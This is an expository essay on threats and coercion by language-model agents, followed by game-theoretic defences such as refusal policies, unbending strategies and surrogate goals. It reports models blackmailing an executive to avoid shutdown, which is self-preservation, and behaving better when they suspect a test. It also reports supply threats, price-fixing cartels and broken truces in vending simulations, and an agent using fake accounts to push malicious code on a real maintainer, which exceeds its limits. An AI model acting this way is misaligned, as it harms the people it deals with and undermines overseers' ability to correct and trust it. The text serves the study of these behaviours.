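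Some models rarely made threats even when told to coerce. Across all the settings in which Smith and colleagues tried coercion, Claude Opus 4.6 threatened its target in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. These were two of the six models that played A, so the 53.5% measures the effect of telling a model to coerce rather than the effect of a threat.

Looking only at the runs with threats doesn't solve the problem. Scheduling runs in which A escalated its threats scored 0.40 below the baseline. Escalation may make targets less cooperative, but an agent also has most reason to escalate when the target has already refused, so the low scores could equally reflect the kind of target A faced.

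### What a target's reasons can show

Nozick's conditions for coercion require the target to comply at least partly to avoid the threatened harm. The target's written reasons may not show whether it did. In three other settings, where the target had to approve or reject a proposal that broke its rules, instructions to coerce raised approvals by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. When these targets approved a proposal after a threat, they never gave the threat as a reason. When they rejected one, they named the coercion 80% of the time and wrote that it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time.

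Taken at face value, this means that the threats did nothing and the approvals came from A's arguments. Smith and colleagues point out another reading, familiar from research on people and states, in which the target gives way because of the threat but cites the arguments to save face. The messages would look the same in either case.

Another reason not to rely on the targets' explanations is that they were addressed to the agent that had made the threat, and a target that admits a threat worked invites another one. The targets in these settings also ran with their separate reasoning step switched off, so there was no private reasoning to compare with what they told the agent. Even private reasoning can leave out something that affected the decision. The seller of the cologne wrote privately that it didn't want to risk the deal, which is better evidence than a polite message to the buyer,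 but it doesn't prove that the seller would have refused $30 if the buyer hadn't claimed to have reached its limit.

The statements that threats had no bearing come from rejections, where the threat failed, so they can't show whether threats influenced the approvals.

Comparing approval rates across agents gives some evidence about whether threats work that doesn't depend on anyone's explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never threatened and Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its coercion runs, yet each won approval in 18% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in all of their coercion runs and won approval in only 13% and 12%. Threats are therefore unlikely to be the main reason targets approved. But these models may also differ in how well they argue, and 42% of the coercion runs contained a false claim, which could have swayed the target instead.

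Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which examines how models reason about threats and offers rather than how well they use them. This reasoning matters because a target that mistakes a threat for an ordinary offer may respond to it differently. To find out whether a threat changed a decision, though, an experimenter has to run the same conversation many times with and without the threat, changing nothing else, and compare how often the target gives in. Varying the threat would show what the target responds to. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which studies ways to divert threats onto harmless targets, includes aggressive, calm and subtle wordings in its test material, as well as pointless threats. If a target gave in as readily to a pointless threat as to a serious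 one, it would be reacting to the language rather than the threatened harm.

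## Threats that language-model agents choose without being told to

Smith and colleagues' scheduling assistants had instructions to coerce, so their threats are weak evidence of what a model would do on its own. In other experiments, researchers give a language model a goal and a situation in which a threat might help, without telling it to make one. The model's weights stay fixed during these tests, so it isn't learning threats by trial and error as the reinforcement learners did. Any tendency to threaten comes from its earlier training, the prompt, or both.

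### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

The best-known case involves Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's description of the test. Anthropic gave the model access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

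Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then tested 16 models from several developers in a study also called *Agentic Misalignment*. In the main scenario, the model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. Its inbox showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that this executive was having an affair. The prompt did not suggest blackmail.

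Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest blackmail rate, at 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta blackmailed the executive in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The messages could be complete threats in the sense used here. In one demonstration, a Claude model wrote that it would send evidence of the affair to the executive's wife and the board if he shut it down, and would keep the matter confidential if he didn't.

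A model that is about to be shut down has almost nothing more to lose by making a threat, or by carrying it out if the executive refuses. Even a small chance of success would then make the threat worthwhile. But the tests stopped once the model had sent its message, so they measured how often models make threats but not whether a model would have published the secret or whether an executive would have given in.

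Lynch and colleagues also varied the two pressures on the model, the conflict over goals and the threat of replacement. Many models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal. When both pressures were removed, no model blackmailed anyone, even though it still knew about the affair, so compromising information was not enough by itself to prompt a threat.

### How much the scenario explains

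Critics object that the scenario leaves the model little else to do. Anthropic had said the same about its original test, which it designed so that Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it tended to send pleas to the people making the decision. Lynch and colleagues conceded the same limitation and added that their emails put all the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to treat every fact as something to use.

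The researchers replied that models from competing developers behaved similarly, which suggests a general problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Another answer is that the models could always have accepted being replaced. A model that ruled out blackmail would have done nothing or written an ineffective protest. The 96% rate is therefore good evidence that these models lacked a firm rule against blackmail, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would use it in an ordinary office, where an agent could ask for a meeting or write to someone else.

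The models may also have recognized that the scenario was fictional and played along. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it concluded were real and 6.5% of those it concluded were tests. One would expect the opposite if the model blackmailed people only because it thought they were fictional. The comparison isn't a true experiment, though, because the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

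Later training reduced blackmail in Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on a wider range of behaviour in the more recent Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without extra safeguards. In about 2,900 audits, other AI models invented situations to try to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 scored very low for most kinds of misconduct on its own initiative, a category that includes acting to preserve itself.

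However, low scores have become harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 said it might be in a test about as often as Claude Opus 4.8, and more often than Claude Mythos Preview. If newer models share Claude Opus 4's tendency to behave better when they suspect a test, some of the improvement could come from the models recognising the tests.

### A supplier's threat in a business simulation

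In a second group of tests, the model runs a business for a simulated year instead of handling the events of a single afternoon. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark, made by the testing company Andon Labs, in which a model operates a simulated vending machine business. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

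Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reproduces the prompt for the Arena. The prompt does not mention threats, but each agent has to maximise its profits relative to its competitors'. After a year, "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating", and the rest will be shut down.

Andon Labs put an early version of Mythos Preview in competition with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The early version turned a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply in order to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did anything like this, although both had already struck Andon Labs as more aggressive than earlier Claude models.

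This is the closest known match to the parts supplier that threatens to stop shipping. The main difference is that Mythos Preview first created the dependence it exploited, as Zimmerman's employer did by giving the islanders no way to leave. It created that dependence by selling wholesale to a competitor, which is ordinary business, so an observer who saw only that step would have had no reason to object.

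The prompt also makes carrying out the threat less harmful to the wholesaler's objective, just as rewarding the parts supplier for its profit minus B's did, and here it could even help. Suppose the wholesaler earns 4 a day from supplying the competitor, and the competitor earns 6 a day from reselling the goods. Cutting off the supply costs the wholesaler 4 a day and the competitor 6, so the wholesaler's lead grows by 2 a day. Some of the competitor's customers may also switch to the wholesaler's machine.

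When carrying out a threat would profit the one making it, the target has little assurance that complying will prevent the harm, as in Shavell and Spier's model. The competitor is safe only while its compliance is worth more to the wholesaler than cutting off its supply. Control over the competitor's prices could be worth that much, because every price increase sends customers to the other machines.

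Anthropic does not report how many runs this happened in or how the competitor replied, so the episode shows that the model could arrive at such a threat, but not how often it would or whether the threat worked. Anthropic regretted that Andon Labs had not been able to test the final version. It expected that version to do at least modestly better because of other internal tests, but those tests rarely combined several agents with a long task.

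### Later models in the same simulation

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely dropped these tactics and that Fable 5 partly returned to them. In one case, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The plan was not yet a threat, but it had the same two steps as Mythos Preview's scheme.

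Fable 5 more often tried to cooperate with its competitors at the customers' expense. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, chance would put Fable 5 at least that far ahead about 5% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but the share proposing coordination was still more than twice as high.

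Even so, Fable 5 finished behind both of the other models in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 did much better, setting a record on the benchmark while inventing bids from suppliers and breaking truces with competitors. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. After breaking an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3.

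Opus 5 also started selling wholesale without being told to. It offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. This is an offer when compared with a baseline in which Opus 5 sold them nothing, because a competitor that declines is no worse off than before. It could become a threat later, if a competitor relies on the discount and Opus 5 proposes to withdraw it. An auditor would have to follow the whole relationship to see this change, because a single email would not reveal it.

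Five days before these results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's audits cover many short situations, while Andon Labs puts a model under competitive pressure for a simulated year. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described its own testing of that kind as limited.

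### Conditional threats in nuclear crisis games

Researchers began putting language models in charge of simulated states before these business tests existed. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight imaginary nations. All five tended to escalate conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models made more aggressive choices than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Neither study was designed to follow a threat from when it was made to how the other side responded.

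In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played 21 two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public statement of intent and a private action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only on the next turn, so a player could bluff.

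Payne counted 285 statements with an explicit "if you do this, we will do that" structure, and the models made them at very different rates. The table also shows how often each model's action was within a small margin of the move it had announced, and how often it was more aggressive or less aggressive than that move.

| Model | Conditional threats | Threats per 100 turns (approximate) | Action matched announcement | More aggressive | Less aggressive |
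|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34 | 18 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 6 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 241 | 86 | 75% | 10% | 15% |

The last three columns cover every announced move, so they only indirectly show whether the models carried out their conditional threats. Payne judged that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to match its threats with action. In one game, it warned of "appropriate measures" if its opponent, Claude, used nuclear weapons. Claude had already begun limited nuclear strikes, while GPT-5.2 was still only signalling with its own arsenal. It is hard to hold a threatener to such vague wording, and Claude concluded that it was time to press harder.

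Claude did nearly the reverse. It usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but 60% to 70% of its more serious actions went beyond what it had announced. Its opponents could have seen this in the record of earlier turns but did not adjust. Claude threatened to destroy the opponent's cities in 64% of its games but never launched an all-out nuclear war.

### How opponents responded

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the conditional threats. The rate was nearly the same for Claude (29%) and GPT-5.2 (27%), even though their reputations differed sharply. After actions at the nuclear level, which include alerts and shows of force, opponents backed down 25% of the time. After the actual use of nuclear weapons, the figure was 14% or 18%, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses.

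Payne concludes from this that threats usually failed. This is too strong for threats meant to deter. If a state threatens to retaliate if its opponent crosses a line, and the opponent carries on as before without crossing it, the threat may well have worked. Payne counts it as a failure because the opponent did not de-escalate. That count is a fair test only of compellence, which requires the target to change course. Many of GPT-5.2's threats were warnings against further advances, and they make up most of the total.

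The 27% should also be compared with how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because leaders tend to make threats when the other side is already advancing. Smith and colleagues' data on escalating threats had the same problem.

The rules also discouraged concessions. Territory moved towards the side that took the more aggressive action, and the wider the gap between the two actions, the more territory moved. A large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession while its opponent held firm would therefore lose territory faster. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Payne considers this alarming and suggests that training may have made it hard for them to capitulate, but a player that simply understood the scoring would also have avoided those options.

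GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of those with a fixed last turn, where its average action was more than twice as aggressive. In one of these fixed-length games, it held back for 18 turns. Gemini dismissed its nuclear warnings as a bluff and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. If a threatener often backs down, its opponent may not believe it when it is serious, and both sides then suffer harm that a believable threat would have prevented.

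These games are weaker evidence of spontaneous threats than the business simulations. The prompt called for a conditional statement of resolve on every turn, so a player that followed the format had to say something close to a threat. The game also gave one of the two leaders a doctrine of massive retaliation and a reputation for unpredictability. The models did choose how explicit to be, what to threaten, and whether to carry out the threat. In one game Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the other side's population centres, adding that "we either win together or perish together", while GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians.

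### Pressure on a real software maintainer

In all the cases so far, the targets were characters or other models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted against real people during one of its tests, a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

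In one incident during a UK cyber test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code and that the institute found no resulting harm. The institute also said the test conditions were unlike those of the model's commercial use.

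This was attempted coercion if the fake accounts made refusing unpleasant, through complaints that would stop once the maintainer gave in. A threat works the same way, by attaching a penalty to one of the target's choices. If the accounts only made it look as though many users wanted the change, they were deceiving the maintainer about demand. Most pressure campaigns do some of both. The maintainer refused, so the campaign was at most a failed attempt at coercion.

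The incident also bears on how far simulations can be trusted. Andon Labs found that Fable 5 often excused its conduct in the simulated vending business on the grounds that nobody there was real. The agents in the institute's test acted on the live internet, against people they could have harmed. They may not have known this, since an agent with a challenge to solve may assume that everyone it meets is part of the exercise.

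### Reward, imitation or cues

There are three possible explanations for why a model would make a threat that nobody asked for. It may have earned reward for similar behaviour in training. It may be continuing a familiar kind of story, since human writing is full of blackmailers and ruthless traders. Or it may be responding to a prompt that makes a threat the obvious next step. All three can be true at once, but they call for different remedies, so it matters whether the evidence can distinguish them.

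The cues affect the models' behavior. Blackmail disappeared when Lynch and colleagues removed both the goal conflict and the replacement, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in games with deadlines. The effect of the deadlines is harder to isolate, because each deadline belonged to a scenario with its own story.

Cues can't be the whole explanation, because different models responded differently to the same cues. Given the same Arena prompt, Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 only joined them and GPT-5.5 refused. Payne makes a similar argument about the crisis games, where each model played both leaders and kept a recognisable style in either role. These differences must come from something in the models' training.

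The models could plausibly have learned the threats themselves from human text. The blackmail scenario resembles the plot of a thriller. Mythos 5's fake accounts resemble a tactic from the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, which came to light in 2024. Accounts that were probably fake had complained to the tool's overworked maintainer until he shared control with a newcomer, who later inserted a back door. Discussions of that attack are easy to find online, so a model could have learned the method from them.

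One of the five models in Rivera and colleagues' study was a version of GPT-4 that had learned to predict text but had not been further trained to act as an assistant. It chose the most severe actions of the five. Training on human text can therefore produce aggressive behaviour without rewarding it, and the later training seems to restrain that behaviour. Payne similarly suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained, but acknowledges that an outsider can't prove it. Both studies concern escalation in general, so they support this account of threats only by analogy.

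Agents can also learn to make threats from reward alone, without any human text. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, small networks trained without any text still learned to extort. A language model trained at length on competitive tasks could probably learn the same thing. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained learned only to bargain hard, but it had no way to harm the seller.

Andon Labs goes further and attributes the misbehaviour it sees to training environments that reward it. As evidence, it describes a run in which Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, then later pursued it as "market stabilization". But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect, not how much harm it does. Training would produce that pattern if it penalised only the misconduct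 that graders noticed. The pattern could also have other causes, such as how strongly human writing condemns each offence, and a finished model's behaviour can't show what its training rewarded.

The order of the releases also leaves the role of reward training unclear. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were aggressive, Opus 4.8 was much less so, Fable 5 was more aggressive than Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 bargained harder still. Opus 4.8 would be difficult to explain if more reward training always produced more coercion. The developer's other choices evidently make a difference, but each release changed too many things at once to show which ones.

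The evidence counts against the explanation that the models did not know the rules. Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal before pursuing it. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during reckless or destructive actions and found signs that the model represented those actions as transgressions.

A developer could learn more by running the same scenario on copies of one model saved at different points in training. If the copy that has only learned to predict text already blackmails, then imitating text is enough to produce the behavior. If blackmail becomes more common during training on competitive tasks, reward is contributing to it. Only the developers have these copies, and no one has published such a comparison for blackmail or for the supply threat.

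Outsiders could instead change whether the threat would be useful. In the blackmail test, the secret could belong to someone with no influence over whether the model is replaced. A model pursuing its goal would have no reason to threaten that person, but one completing a familiar plot might do so anyway. In the Arena, Andon Labs could reward each agent only for its own profit and leave out the shutdown. If the supply threats stopped, the contest described in the prompt was driving them. If they continued, the model would be making them even when cutting off supplies would cost it money.

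## Making agents poor targets for threats

An agent learns to threaten only if enough targets give in. People who deploy an agent usually can't control how other agents learn, but they can choose how their own agent responds to threats.

### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is a policy of never giving in to threats. In the usual example, the threatener demands 20, and carrying out the threat harms the target by 100 and the threatener by 30. A threatener that knows the target will refuse has nothing to gain from making the threat. The policy also deters a reinforcement learner that doesn't know about it, because training makes the learner less likely to repeat threats that never succeed.

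A target can deter threats without refusing every time. At these values a threatener breaks even when 60% of its threats succeed, so if the target gives in 55% of the time, the threatener loses an average of 2.5 per threat. If threatened anyway, this target loses 56 on average, compared with 100 if it always refused. However, a threatener needs far more attempts to learn that a target gives in 55% of the time than to learn that it never does. And if the threatener loses almost nothing by doing the harm, the target has to refuse almost every time to deter it.

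An agent that refuses threats can lose more than one that gives in if the threats keep coming. When threateners always follow through, an agent that gives in loses 20 per threat and one that refuses loses 100, so a policy of refusal has to prevent more than 80% of threats to be worthwhile. When they follow through only a quarter of the time, preventing just over 20% is enough.

Threats can continue because a threatener misjudges its target, or because its owner trained it on targets that gave in more often and then froze its policy. The threatener may also be unable to tell in advance which targets will refuse. In that case, if 70% of targets give in, it gains an average of 5 per threat, so it threatens everyone and those that refuse suffer the harm. If only 55% give in, threats become unprofitable and everyone is safer. Targets that refuse therefore protect the others, which gives each target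 a reason to let others do the refusing.

A known policy of refusing threats can also provoke threateners. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that such a policy makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents that adopt it, to discourage others from doing so. Baumann doesn't consider this objection decisive. Refusal can also lead to a commitment race, in which the threatener hurries to commit to its threat before the target commits to refusing.

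In the scheduling experiments by Smith and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in too rarely to make coercion worthwhile, but as a result its principal usually ended up with no meeting.

### Telling a threat from a refusal to trade

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them. Suppose agent A, the parts supplier, stops shipping until B pays the surcharge of 4. If A is making a threat, it loses 10 a day by not shipping and has a reason to resume if B holds out. But A's costs may have risen so much that it would lose money at the old price. B's refusal would then end a trade that is still worth 6 a day to B after the surcharge. Let s be the chance that A's costs have risen this much, and assume that a bluffing A gives up at once. B then expects 10(1 − s) a day from refusing and 6 from paying, so it should refuse only if s is below 0.4. If a bluffing A would hold out for a while, the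 threshold is lower.

One way to draw the line is to ask which reputation would benefit B. B is better off if suppliers expect it to pay reasonable prices, but worse off if they expect it to pay whenever someone threatens it. This test is hard to apply in practice because B can't see A's costs, and if A is making a threat, it has an incentive to claim that they have gone up.

Researchers who study threats also include doubtful cases. The experiments in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* give models instructions that list examples of threats worth giving in to. One is an employee who will leave for a competitor, taking inside knowledge, unless given a reasonable raise. Apart from the inside knowledge, this is how people ordinarily negotiate pay. Baumann suggests that teaching machine learning systems to detect threats reliably may be a critical problem.

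In preliminary tests for the same experiments, even strong models often also gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. A pointless threat might be to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign. The researchers suspect that human writing contains few threats that don't matter to the target, so models have little reason to expect them. Anyone could extort such an agent by threatening to do something that takes no money or effort.

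### Extortion without a demand

A target that can recognise a demand may still give in to a threat that nobody announces. A could stop shipping on days when B hasn't paid, without explaining why. This is called implicit extortion. If B is an ordinary reinforcement learner, it earns 6 on days when it pays and 0 when it doesn't, so training makes it pay even if it doesn't realise that another agent is causing the pattern. A rival could also arrange bad reviews whenever a shop's pricing agent cut its prices, and the agent would learn only that price cuts are bad for sales.

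How much this costs the manipulator depends on how often the target explores. Let ε be the share of occasions on which a trained target tries something other than paying. With the usual numbers, the manipulator averages

20(1 − ε) − 30ε = 20 − 50ε

which is positive if ε is below 0.4. At 10% exploration it gains 15 per occasion. The target could explore more to make the manipulation unprofitable, but every refusal costs it 80 more than paying would.

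Early in training, B rarely pays, so punishing every missed payment would be expensive. A can avoid this expense by starting with rewards. It might give B a rebate of 6 whenever B pays the surcharge of 4, so that B earns 12 by paying and 10 by not paying. Once B pays regularly, A can gradually withdraw the rebate and start stopping shipments on days without a payment. B then earns 6 by paying and 0 by not paying. Paying was the better choice throughout, so B's learning rule never favored stopping.

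B would be better off if A expected it to refuse, but an ordinary learner has trouble discovering this. When B pays, it gets its parts that day, and its learning rule reinforces the payment. The losses from being known to pay come later, when A continues the scheme or other agents copy it, and by then B has already updated its policy. To connect these losses to the payment, B's training would have to count rewards over a longer period than B takes to change its policy. Planning ahead doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent that learns to predict its environment will learn that no parts arrive on days when it doesn't pay, and will plan to pay.

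The experiments described earlier mostly support this argument, because naive learners gave in to extorters and to a faster seller that announced nothing. But none of them covers the full case, in which a manipulator accepts a loss to harm a target that can't retaliate.

The argument is also less convincing as a claim that B's owner can do nothing. Freezing B's policy after training prevents A from retraining it, although a policy that learns in context could still adapt to A within an episode. The owner could also train B over a longer horizon, so that it experiences the later demands that giving in attracts. But a longer horizon also lets an agent learn to extort others.

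Another option is to change what the target wants. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), extorters outscored every human opponent but earned less than generous players did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extorters, which reduced their own earnings and the extorters' even more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a program that was either extortionate or generous. Cooperating in every round would have earned them the most against both programs, but led to very unequal scores against the extortionate one. The analysis casts doubt on the idea that people adapt only to raise their own payoffs.

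A designer could imitate this concern for fairness by subtracting λ times the opponent's lead from the agent's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, let g be what the agent gains above the 1 it would get from mutual defection. An extorter with factor χ gains χg, so it leads by (χ − 1)g, and the agent's adjusted reward is

1 + g[1 − λ(χ − 1)]

With λ = 0.5, cooperating still benefits the agent against factors below 3 but not above 3, so the designer can choose how unequal a split the agent will tolerate by setting λ. But the agent would need to know its opponent's payoffs. It would also turn down some good deals with partners who threatened no one but gained more than it did.

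### Strategies that make extortion backfire

A target that always defects gives an extorter no reason to soften its terms, because the extorter gets 1 point a round whatever its extortion factor. A better strategy would reward the extorter for being fairer. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) calls a fixed strategy "unbending" if an extorter facing it always lowers its own score by raising its factor. The definition also requires that the extorter can't change either player's score by adjusting how strongly it reacts to the last round.

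*Outlearning extortioners*, also by Chen and Fu, gives an example that is easy to solve. The target uses a generous zero-determinant strategy, which ensures that its own score falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent's does. The opponent extorts with a factor of 3, so its gain above 1 is three times the target's. If x is the extorter's score and y is the target's, then

x − 1 = 3(y − 1)

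3 − y = 2(3 − x)

The solution is x = 2.2 and y = 1.4. Repeating the calculation for other factors gives:

| Extortion factor | Extorter's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

Here the extorter does worse with a factor of 5 than with a factor of 3, whereas it would do better against a player that always cooperates. An extorter that adjusts its factor to raise its own score will move the factor towards 1.

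The target pays for this while it waits. Against a factor of 3 it earns 1.40 a round, when it could earn 1.91 by cooperating fully. If the extorter becomes fair after n rounds, holding out is worthwhile when

1.40 + 1.60γⁿ > 1.91

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, this holds for n up to 22. A target that refused to cooperate at all would be worse off if it waited more than 15 rounds.

Chen and Fu found several classes of unbending strategies. An optimisation algorithm produced one of these strategies, the PSO Gambler, before anyone had defined what makes a strategy unbending. The PSO Gambler cooperates every time after mutual cooperation, about half the time after its opponent has exploited it, and 12% of the time after mutual defection. After exploiting its opponent, it always defects again.

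Unbending strategies can also influence learners that aren't limited to extortion. Chen and Fu studied a learner that reacts only to its opponent's last move, in a version of the game where a player who cooperates gives up some payoff and the other player gains more. Against strategies in the PSO Gambler's class, the learner does best by always cooperating after its opponent cooperates, provided that the other player gains at least about 1.62 times what the cooperator gives up. But against some of these strategies, a learner that starts out uncooperative can get stuck in permanent defection. The generous strategy in the table leads the learner to cooperate from any starting point.

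These strategies also do well in groups. In *Outlearning extortioners*, extorters almost disappeared from a simulated population of 100 when success strongly affected which strategies spread. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that in a structured population, the share of PSO Gamblers stayed nearly constant as the extortion factor rose, and that the Gamblers made cooperation more resilient.

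The main difficulty is that an unbending player has to forgo short-term gains. Against an extorter that never changed, ordinary reinforcement learning would train the generous strategy away, because full cooperation earns 1.91 instead of 1.40. When Chen and Fu let both players adapt, the result depended partly on which one adapted faster. Unbending players could still enforce fairness while learning quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending.

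The target also needs something to withhold. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion readily emerges when one player has more strategic power than another. A target that can only refuse to pay could still apply the same principle by refusing larger demands more often. Suppose the threatener loses 30 whenever it carries out a threat, and the target pays demands of 5 nine times in ten, demands of 20 six times in ten, and demands of 50 three times in ten. The threatener averages 1.5, 0 and −6 per demand, so it does best by asking for 5.

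### Surrogate goals

A target that refuses to give in still suffers if the threatener carries out the threat. Baumann proposes giving the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that its principal doesn't care about, so that threateners threaten that goal instead of what the principal values.

In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Bob has delegated some decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could have instructed the agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as being as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 without harming Bob.

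With the usual numbers, a target pays a demand of 20 in 80% of cases and suffers harm of 100 in the rest, so it loses 36 per threat on average. A surrogate goal reduces this loss to 16, all from payments. The threatener gains 10 on average either way, so it has no reason to punish the target for adopting the goal. The goal removes the damage from threats that fail, but it doesn't prevent threats or payments.

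For this to work, Alice has to believe that the agent cares about burnt money and has to prefer threatening to burn it. If both threats require the same resources and work equally well, she has no reason to choose the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes giving the agent a surrogate goal that it cares about slightly more than the original one. Bob could instead make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this would hurt him if Alice ignored the surrogate goal.

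Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* why a slight preference may not be enough. Alice may know things about her costs that Bob doesn't. If she owns the local newspaper, she might be able to run $100 of advertisements for $40, and burning $100 would be a poor substitute. Bob could make the agent care just as much about $40 being burned, but this would make threats against him cheaper for everyone. He has to weigh a better chance of deflecting threats against a weaker bargaining position.

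A surrogate goal is also hard to make credible, because people often infer what an agent wants from what it does. Spending Bob's money to stop others from burning theirs would be convincing but wasteful, and an agent that never did so would seem not to care. The agent might also want to hide its surrogate goal, since nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about. Baumann suggests building the goal into an AI system from the start and making the system's goals open to inspection.

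The agent could care about burnt money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat. This would avoid the waste, but the agent would again have to distinguish threats from everything else. It would also help if the agent cared more about larger amounts of burnt money. Alice could then strengthen her threat by threatening to burn more, without adding the advertisements to it.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

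Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also had a pointless threat.

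The models had to either give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the models gave in. A perfect method would make a model give in to each surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the matching ordinary threat, and would change nothing else about the model.

The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** The prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
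- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** The model decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation.
- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator:** The steps are the same, but the researchers train a model specifically to do the rewriting.

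A model might be less likely to give in to a threat if its context shows that the threat is harmless to its principal. Separate conversations keep this information out of the last step of the scaffolding, where the model receives only what looks like an ordinary threat.

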